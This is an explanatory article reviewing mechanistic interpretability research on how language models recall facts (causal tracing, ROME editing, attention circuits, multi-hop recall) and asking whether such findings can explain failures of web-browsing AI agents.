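# Do findings about how language models recall single facts explain the failures of AI agents?

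## Short-answer experiments, agent failures and what it means for a finding to generalize

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Most of its successes with large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come from very short tasks. A researcher gives the model an unfinished sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model supplies the next word, and the researcher works out which parts of the network produced it. The best-known of these tasks is factual recall, in which the model produces a fact it stored during training.

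Companies increasingly use the same models as agents. An agent carries out a task over many steps. It searches the web, edits files or calls other software, reads the result and continues from there. It can fail at any step, or fail even though no single step looks faulty. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried several standard interpretability tools on a web-browsing agent. They judge that progress in explaining language models has not yet brought comparable success in explaining agents. Whether that progress can bring such success depends a good deal on what one expects to carry over.

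### Inside a language model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds something to it. A vector x that enters a layer leaves as x + a + m, where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer or FFN). Because layers add to the vector without overwriting it, researchers can examine what one component contributed without having to interpret the whole network at once, as Sawant and Krejčí explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then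 converts the logits into probabilities. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" should be far more probable than any other token.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, so a head at "of" can copy information from "Tower". An MLP layer processes one position at a time. At "Tower" it can add what the model has stored about the landmark, but it can use the word "Eiffel" only through what attention heads have already copied to that position. A circuit is a small set of heads and MLP layers that accounts for a behavior. Localization means attributing a behavior to a few layers, components or token positions.

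A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal states. To build one for the running example, a researcher would record the residual stream at "of" for a few thousand prompts about landmarks, label each prompt by whether the model then named the wrong city, and fit weights that give the errors high scores. AUC, a measure of how well the probe works, is the chance that it scores a random error above a random correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Even a probe with a high AUC may rely on information that the model doesn't use to produce the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which experiments on the network then have to confirm.

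Probes find only what researchers choose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features nobody specified in advance. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature responds to just one, such as Parisian landmarks. Attribution graphs use these features to map which ones caused which others, and finally the output, on one prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that such a graph accounts for a single number, usually the logit of one next token, which in the running example would be "Paris".

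In steering, a researcher changes the internal states instead of reading them, by adding a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. For example, the researcher might subtract the average state over prompts about Paris from the average over prompts about Rome, then add the difference at the word "of". If this works, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

These tools support different kinds of claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) arrange them on a ladder borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A probe shows that a state and a behavior are correlated. An intervention such as steering shows that changing the state changes the behavior, on average, over the prompts that the researcher tried. The top rung concerns whether a particular output would have been different if a particular state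 had been different. Joshi and colleagues hold that such claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Unfortunately, anyone investigating an agent's failure wants to make this kind of claim, because the failure happened in a single run.

### Why researchers chose one-token answers

Much of the work on short answers relies on activation patching, and the procedure shows why short answers were attractive. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, sets it out as three runs of the model. In the first, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the researcher saves the internal states. In the second, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, except that at one layer and one token position the researcher replaces the state with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that state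 was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the information sits. (Causal tracing, the technique behind the most influential account of factual recall, is a form of patching.)

The map is readable because each run produces one number. The researcher calculates the difference between the probability of "Paris" with and without the patch. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends a slightly different number, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", partly because it also detects components that make the right answer less likely. A longer answer is harder to reduce to one number. If the patched model writes a paragraph about the Colosseum, it may give the location in the second sentence or not at all, and once one token differs between the two runs, the model generates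 every later token from a different text.

Short prompts are also easy to pair. "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key to the cabinet" by "is". The two prompts differ by one word, so any difference in the model's internal states must come from that word. Researchers can instead corrupt a prompt with random noise, but *Best Practices* recommends swapping a word, because the prompt still resembles the ordinary text the model saw in training and the researcher has a specific alternative answer to measure against.

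Sharkey and colleagues call the outcome "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. Researchers picked tasks that were simple to define and study, and success on those tasks gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. Attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well, according to the review. This doesn't make the choice of simple tasks a mistake, because a method that can't explain why a model answers "Paris" to a factual question is unlikely to explain what an agent does in a browser session.

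### How agents work and how they fail

The four researchers who ran the web-agent experiment, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, also wrote a position paper on the general problem. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* describes an agent as a loop. The agent observes its surroundings (the text of a web page, for instance), adds the observation to its record of the task so far, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the surroundings, and the agent observes the result, compares it with what it expected, and repeats the cycle. In the paper's notation, the action at step t is a_t = π(h_t, x_t), where x_t is the current observation as tokens, h_t is the history, and π is the policy, the rule that uses both to choose an action. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on its old state and on a_t.

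So the model's output helps determine its later input, which never happens in the Eiffel Tower experiment. If a researcher changes one word at the third step, the original and altered runs may be on unrelated web pages by the fifth. A single action also usually takes many tokens to write, and each token requires another pass through the network.

Even the strongest agents still fail often. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, gives agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Claude Fable 5.2, announced on November 9 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3% at high effort, the highest score in the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Scores are rising fast, since its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional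 standard on nearly three projects in five.

A score like this counts failures without sorting them by cause, which the position paper offers a way to do. In a surface-level failure, the error lies in a single piece of output. In the paper's example, an agent asked to find attractions near the most popular sight in Hong Kong picks a suitable link but leaves a closing parenthesis out of the click command, which makes the command invalid. A trajectory-level failure develops over several steps of the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its observations, reasoning and actions on one task. In the example of this kind, an agent asked for Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics for Portugal from espn.com searches Google for his statistics and clicks on his name. Both actions are well formed, but they take the agent to Wikipedia instead of espn.com.

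Aghzal and colleagues count the retrieval of a wrong fact from the model's memory among the surface-level failures, along with malformed arguments and invalid commands. If findings about factual recall help anywhere with agents, one would expect it to be there. For trajectory-level failures the authors are pessimistic, because the standard methods rest on assumptions that such failures break:

- Localizability: a few components or token positions, within one step, account for the behavior.
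- Stationarity: the researcher has a fixed baseline for comparison. An agent's context grows and its environment changes after every action. A wrong decision may also precede its visible consequences by several steps that run perfectly well, and then the researcher who examines the step where things broke is examining the wrong step.
- A closed system: everything that matters happens inside the model. A website that changes overnight can turn the same internal computation from a success into a failure.

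This diagnosis is useful, though some of it is true by definition. The taxonomy sorts failures by how well they meet the assumptions of existing methods, so those methods should be expected to fall short on the failures that fit the assumptions least. Only experiments can settle how many real failures belong in that group and how badly the methods do on them. The categories are also not sharply separated, as the paper acknowledges. Its test case is an agent that names page elements that do not exist. The error shows in a single command, but the paper classes it as trajectory-level because the command reflects a plan that does not fit the website.

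### Four things that might generalize

Suppose a researcher has shown that certain layers supply "Paris" in answer to the Eiffel Tower prompt. The claim that this result "generalizes" to agents could mean any of four things. This four-way classification is the reference's own.

1. The specific finding generalizes if the same components do the same work in the agent.
2. The kind of mechanism generalizes if the agent's failure has the same form, whichever components are involved. An example is memory competing with context: what the model has stored about websites in general might win out over the text of the page in front of it.
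3. The method generalizes if patching, probing or attribution graphs give usable answers in the new setting, whatever those answers turn out to be.
4. The practical use generalizes if a detector still picks out errors, or a correction still repairs them, whether or not anyone understands why.

The specific finding is the most demanding of these, and it can fail to generalize even when no agent is involved. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. Some variants differed in using active or passive sentences, for example, and others in using names or single letters. Circuits from one variant often failed on the other, and in seven pairs neither variant's circuit worked on the other. In the remaining 129 pairs, the circuit transferred in at least one direction, so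 circuits can generalize to some extent. But since switching from names to letters can make a circuit fail, it would be unreasonable to dismiss short-answer research just because an agent uses different layers.

The claim that short-answer experiments and agent failures involve the same kind of mechanism is looser and harder to refute. Many failures can be described after the fact as the model relying on its memory instead of its context. That description explains a failure only when an intervention supports it, for example when weakening the contribution of memory makes the agent follow the page.

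Practical use requires the least understanding. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a probe that tracks only a correlation can be good enough, as long as the correlation holds in the setting where the probe will be used. But detecting an error and correcting it require separate tests. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behavior.

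All four senses concern a change of task. Trott (2025) considers a change of model in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, and finds that the field has no coherent theory of when a mechanism in one model should appear in another. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four small models, each trained from several random starting points. The heads emerged at about the same stage of training every time, but their location in the network varied more. If an agent experiment uses a newer model than the original recall study, both the model and the task have changed, and either change could explain why a result fails to carry over.

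## How a model recalls one fact, and how well the account has replicated

According to the standard account of factual recall, a language model retrieves stored information about a subject from its MLP layers while it processes the last token of the subject's name. The account dates from 2022 and 2023, and most of its evidence comes from two models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, from 2019) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both are far too weak to work as agents today, but later researchers have tested the claim on newer models and on other kinds of knowledge.

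### Causal tracing

To find where a model keeps a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, damaged the model's information about the subject and then repaired one internal state at a time. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is its location, and the object, which the model has to supply, is "Seattle". Causal tracing follows the three runs of activation patching, with random noise in place of a second landmark:

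1. In the clean run, the researchers save the model's internal states for the prompt as it stands.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the model's token vectors, so the model can no longer tell reliably which landmark the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researchers put back one saved state, at one layer and one position.

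Write P[o] for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, P\*[o] for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*,h[o] for its probability when the researchers restore the state h. Two differences matter:

- Total effect = P[o] − P\*[o]
- Indirect effect of h = P\*,h[o] − P\*[o]

The total effect is how much the noise costs the model. The indirect effect is how much of that cost a single repair recovers.

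Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct object had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.5 percentage points. They then restored the outputs of ten neighboring MLP layers, centered on layer 17 of 48, at the last token of the subject. This raised the probability to 15.0%, an indirect effect of about 6.5 points, or roughly a third of the total effect. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered at most 1.6 points.

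Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Restoring ten attention layers there raised the probability to 16.5%, slightly more than restoring MLP layers at the subject had. The researchers found this unsurprising, since any information about the answer has to reach that position, but they had not expected strong effects so much earlier in the sentence.

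A further test supports the role of the MLP layers. The researchers restored a state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP layers there at their values from the corrupted run, a procedure they call severing. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, so those states had their effect through the MLP layers above them. Severing the attention layers made much less difference. The researchers concluded that the middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and output stored properties of the subject, which attention in the upper layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

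Recall was "localized" only in a loose sense. Restoring a single MLP layer generally did almost nothing, so the researchers restored ten at a time, a fifth of the network. Some prompts also differed from the average. When the model was asked who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and its answer about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters did not depend on "Electric".

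### Using the location to edit a fact

If a middle MLP layer stores the Space Needle's location, changing that layer should change the model's answer about where it is. Meng and colleagues built a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this.

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key k is the vector that reaches W when the layer processes the end of "Space Needle". The value Wk is what the layer then adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers:

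1. run the model on the name after several short random texts and average the resulting keys, which gives k\*;
2. search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, while changing as little as possible how the model continues "Space Needle is a";
3. replace W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which keys the layer usually receives. The edit works because multiplying the new matrix by k\* cancels the denominator and gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. That number should be small when k has little in common with k\*, so the edit should leave most other facts intact.

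Edits made with ROME mostly changed the intended fact and left similar facts alone. On a test set of 7,500 false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL rated the new object as more likely than the true one practically every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, it rated the true object as more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the new facts just as well, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

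Edits also generalized best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had pointed. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. They noted that the edits work in one direction only: a model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the statement that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. (Questions that combine an edited fact with a second one are harder still, and belong to the next section.)

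### From the subject to the answer

Knowing where a model stores information about the Space Needle doesn't explain how it selects the city rather than the height. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed a three-step explanation based on about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

As the model processes the last token of a subject such as "Iron Man", early MLP layers first add many associations to the state at that position, which comes to resemble the tokens for "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To measure this, the researchers converted the state into its 50 most likely tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share approached half in the upper layers. Removing the output of ten early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs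 reduced it by less than 30%.

The final position in the prompt then receives information about the relation, which in "Beats Music is owned by" is ownership. The researchers stopped the final position from attending to particular words over a few layers at a time, a method they call attention knockout. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject cut the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject cut it by up to 60%, but at later layers. So information about the relation arrives before information about the subject.

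Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer, "Apple", from the enriched subject. The heads do more than copy, because the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average when tokens were ordered by how strongly the subject's state favored them. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output had the final answer as its top token in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Attention is therefore the usual route, although in nearly a third of prompts no attention layer's output had the answer as its top token.

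The two accounts agree on the order of events but differ on where the facts are stored. Meng and colleagues attribute storage to the middle MLP layers. Geva and colleagues found that earlier MLP layers contribute too, and that some attention heads hold subject-answer pairs in their own weights. They found such a head in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined the extraction step more closely and found that several kinds of attention head add their contributions together. Subject heads attend to the subject, relation heads to the relation, and mixed heads to both. A relation head that responds to "plays the sport of" promotes many sports at once, and the subject's contribution helps single out the right one. Subject heads can also extract an attribute that the prompt didn't ask about, so a correct answer means only that the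 relevant contributions outweighed the irrelevant ones.

### A circuit for athletes' sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed study of how a model recalls a single kind of fact. It covers how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, completes prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The 1,500 athletes in the study played baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gave each athlete's correct sport a probability above 50%.

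The circuit they found matches the three-step account well. The first two attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a state from which a linear probe can read the sport. Attention heads in the middle and upper layers, especially one in layer 16, then carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

Google DeepMind checked this description by replacing parts of the network with simpler ones. Replacing everything above layer 16 with a linear probe, built from the weights of the layer 16 head, lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The researchers then also deleted the text before the athlete's name and removed the attention layers from layer 2 upward. Accuracy was still as high as 94% when they kept enough MLP layers, and 85% when they kept only those up to layer 6. The test without the earlier text is the most relevant to agents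 because it means the model looks up Michael Jordan's sport whenever it reads his name, whether or not it has been asked to.

The researchers also hoped to explain, neuron by neuron, how the MLP layers do the lookup, but they did not succeed. Their simplest hypothesis was that certain neurons respond to "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and output everything the model knows about him. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. But when the researchers replaced neurons one at a time, mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. A second hypothesis was that the first few MLP layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers look up. But an athlete's sport was already becoming easier to read in those first layers, where the codes should have been meaningless. The researchers think this hypothesis is partly right, which made it difficult to prove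 or rule out.

Google DeepMind's fourth post argues that there may be nothing more to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball. The task is nearly pure memorization, so the network has no general rule to apply and no reason to form meaningful intermediate steps. Its five MLP layers, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, act as one large lookup table. The argument is conceptual and the post doesn't claim to prove it, but it fits the failure well and suggests that the difficulty comes more from the task than from the tools. Tasks with some structure could be easier to interpret, even if they are more complicated.

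*Fact Finding* recommends treating the lookup as a black box and studying what later layers do with its output. It predicts that other simple lookups will resemble the one for sports, but warns that recall in several steps may not. In a later comment, Neel Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and a reason to move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

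ROME seemed to confirm causal tracing because both methods identified the same layers on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the two methods also agree on individual facts. If tracing shows that GPT-J stores one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" measured the tracing effect as the fraction of the lost probability that a repair restored. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so a repair that brought it back to about 46% would score one half. The paper then used ROME to edit 652 facts at each of nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was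 close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME alone may be a weak test of tracing. Its average score was above 96% at every layer the researchers tried except the last, so nearly all the variation could come from that one layer. But the researchers also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of the variation unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite the same noise that causal tracing uses, which is of little practical interest.

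Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so editing one layer may override what several others contribute. In the comments on *Fact Finding*, Nanda similarly described ROME's edits as louder facts that drown out the old ones.

Causal tracing may still describe where information sits during recall. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, which is also the best token to edit on average. But a successful edit is weak evidence that a fact is stored where the edit was made, because edits succeed almost everywhere. Someone who has correctly located an error in an agent may also be no closer to fixing it, since locating a fact didn't reliably show where to edit it, even for one-word answers in a 6-billion-parameter model.

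### Common sense, and models that do not know the answer

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing to judgments that depend on a whole sentence, rather than to facts with one right answer, such as the location of the Space Needle. The models, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, had to label statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" as true and "Tree kick ball" as false.

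Without training on the task, GPT-2 XL labeled 51.3% of the statements in one dataset correctly, which is close to guessing, and the traces showed no pattern. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 77.1% and clear patterns appeared. The patterns again involved MLP layers, but earlier ones. The effect peaked at layer 5 for the subject and the verb, compared with around layer 17 for facts in the same model. On test data, edits worked best at the verb for one dataset and at the object for the other, whereas edits to facts work best at the end of the subject.

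So the kind of mechanism carried over to a new type of knowledge, but its location didn't. The traces from the untrained model matter more for agents. Meng and colleagues, Geva and colleagues, Hase and colleagues and Google DeepMind all based their analyses on facts that the model already got right, because a model has to know a fact before anyone can find where it is stored. The standard account therefore describes successful recall. Someone investigating an agent that retrieved a wrong fact starts from a failure, and Gupta and colleagues found that tracing gave no clear result when the model couldn't do the task.

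### Other model families

Until 2025, the evidence came largely from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models included Meta's LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek models built on LLaMA or Qwen. For each model, the researchers sampled 100 facts that it could recall.

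They began with causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL and the smallest LLaMA model, restoring the early MLP layers at the subject's last token had a large effect, as the standard account predicts. In Qwen and the Qwen-based DeepSeek models, early attention layers stood out instead. But when the researchers severed the most influential layers of each kind, the MLP layers mattered far more in all four of the models they examined most closely:

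| Model | Where restoring states stood out | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLP layers | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Early MLP layers | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Early attention layers | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Early attention layers | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues blame the severing method, arguing that information can bypass a severed attention layer but not a severed MLP layer. They therefore used a stronger intervention, setting the output of five consecutive layers to zero. In the Qwen-based models, doing this to the early attention layers substantially reduced the number of relevant words among the model's top predictions. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

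That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In Pythia, early attention layers combine the parts of a name, and a model that can't combine "Michael" and "Jordan" will fail to recall his sport wherever it stores the fact. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token names, and Qwen's early attention still stood out, which counts against this explanation. But the explanation could still account for the result of the experiment with zeroed layers.

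The results don't divide neatly by model family either. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, as in Qwen, the damage to recall came from zeroing early attention layers. Early attention also contributed substantially in GPT-2 Large, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. Meng and colleagues had already noticed in 2022 that early attention was more prominent in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. Choe and colleagues tested whether the size of the MLP layers, the number of attention heads, the type of attention or the vocabulary explained the pattern, but none did.

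The finding that early processing at the end of the subject's name matters for recall replicates across the model families. The relative contributions of attention and MLP layers vary with the model and the experiment used to measure them.

### The same model at different stages of training

Even within one model, the components involved in recall change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. They tested 40 snapshots and the final model on 160 facts, including the city of the Eiffel Tower. They used information flow routes rather than causal tracing. To find these routes, they worked backward from the predicted token and kept only the components that contributed more than a set amount.

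The model reached 80% accuracy on locations by the fifth snapshot, but took until the 14th to do so on people's names, such as those of authors and film directors. The set of attention heads involved kept changing after that. The number of active heads grew from 113 of 1,024 in the first snapshot to 423 in the final model. Heads that contributed to nearly everything stayed fairly constant, while those that contributed only to the answers for particular facts changed most. Hakimi and colleagues compared the fact-specific heads in the final model with those in the last of the 40 snapshots, and only 20% of the heads found in either were in both.

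This is less dramatic than it sounds, because two thirds of the training lay between the snapshot, taken after 838 billion tokens, and the final model, trained on about 2.7 trillion. Still, the model could answer most of the questions at both points, even though many of the heads it used to do so had changed. Hakimi and colleagues report that the MLP layers were more stable.

Two other studies suggest that the general form of recall is more stable during training than the particular heads involved. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that recall hardly improves during one stretch of training, while the attention circuits that support it are forming. It showed this by retraining a model from scratch with attention patterns copied from different stages of an earlier run. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) examined models that learn new facts in continued training, and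 reports that their circuits develop in a way consistent with the three-step account. Companies train a model much further before they use it as an agent, so a list of important heads from an earlier version may no longer be accurate even if recall still follows the same steps.

### When memory and the prompt disagree

In all these experiments the model can answer only from memory, whereas an agent may have read something that contradicts its memory. For example, if a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where the tower is, the model can repeat "Rome" from the prompt or recall "Paris" from training.

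In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied short prompts with this kind of conflict, following the scores of the two answers through the network to see which components favored each one. Attention layers affected the outcome more than MLP layers did, and some attention heads specialized in promoting one answer or the other. Changing how strongly the model attended to a few positions was enough to strengthen or weaken one of the answers. Other researchers, whose work *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) summarizes, had similarly distinguished "in-context heads" from "memory heads" by measuring how far each head pushed the output toward one answer over the other.

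This is compatible with the MLP layers' role in recall. If a model looks up the Eiffel Tower's city whenever it reads the name, as Pythia does with athletes' sports, then "Paris" is available even when the prompt says "Rome". Attention heads at the end of the prompt could then determine which city the model outputs. In that case, the lookup would work correctly and the failure would occur when the model selects between the two answers.

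In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, including the dominant role of attention and the specialized heads. The heads were much less specialized in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of similar size to Pythia 6.9B. Correcting that model by strengthening or weakening a few heads would therefore be less effective, although the competition could still take place across many heads.

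Agents face a harder version of the conflict between memory and context. In these prompts, the contradicting statement is close to the question and false by design, so a model that ignores it answers correctly. An agent should usually rely on what it has read rather than what it remembers, but the relevant text may be thousands of tokens back. When a model misreports what a tool returned, its memory may have overridden the result, but it may also have failed to retrieve the result from its context, which would not involve a conflict with memory.

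## Multi-step reasoning: two-step questions, edited facts and written reasoning

The simplest extension of single-fact recall is a question that needs two facts in a row. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to recall that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that his mother was called Lula. Researchers call each fact a hop and Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names, the bridge entity. If the model answers without writing anything down first, both hops have to happen inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning.

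Language models often fail to combine facts that they can recall individually. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. When Llama 3 could answer every single-fact question in the chain, it failed 41% of the two-hop questions and 59% of those with three or four hops. Under the same condition, GPT-J failed 56% of the two-hop questions, 73% of the three-hop questions and 81% of the four-hop questions. Both models are far behind current ones, so the rates are out of date, but the failures are useful for studying how recall works.

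In the standard account of recall, the model looks up a fact while it processes the subject's name. This suggests a reason for failures on two-step questions. The prompt about "Superstition" doesn't contain Stevie Wonder's name, so the model has to identify him first and then look up his mother in the remaining layers.

### Two lookups in one pass

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer".

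To test whether a model identifies the singer, the researchers compared the "Superstition" prompt with the same prompt about "Thriller". They converted the residual stream at the end of the song's title into token probabilities and checked whether the first token of "Stevie Wonder" was more likely with "Superstition" than with "Thriller". At the best layer, this kind of increase occurred for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

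To test whether the model used the singer's identity, they nudged its internal state in the direction that most increased the score for "Stevie Wonder". If the model was using his identity, its answer should have moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. So larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it.

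The results varied widely between types. In the largest model, both tests succeeded on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The tests are also fairly crude, because they record only the direction of a change, however small, and each figure comes from the layer that gave the best result. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues looked for only one route through the network, and a model may combine facts in other ways.

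### Repairing an answer by moving a state to an earlier layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked when each hop happens. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, first removing the questions that each model could answer from only part of the prompt. A model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" has probably learned to associate the two names, so it can answer without identifying Lennon.

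They then used a method called Patchscopes to read the internal states. They copied a state into an unrelated prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, where it replaced the last name. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the state must have contained information about him.

At the end of the word "Imagine", the researchers found the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, for questions it got right, the bridge entity (here, Lennon) became readable early, at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer (Yoko Ono) became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 16.9. In all six models, the bridge entity became readable before the answer.

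This suggests how a model can know both facts and still fail. By the time information about Lennon reaches the end of the prompt, the model may have passed the layers that store facts about his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call back-patching:

1. Run the question and save the state at one token position in a later layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, but insert the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer, say layer 5.
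3. Let the model continue from there.

The state from layer 20 may already represent Lennon, so layers 5 to 20 can now process it almost as if the prompt had named him. The researchers tried back-patching on questions that a model had answered wrongly even though it could recall both facts. It produced the right answer for 32–66% of them, depending on the model and the token position. At the end of the prompt, it worked best when it copied a state from the upper layers into the lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

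These results are good evidence that the model often had the second fact but couldn't retrieve it in time. But luck may have inflated the percentages, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. On average, the bridge entity appeared later when the model failed in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical fix, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

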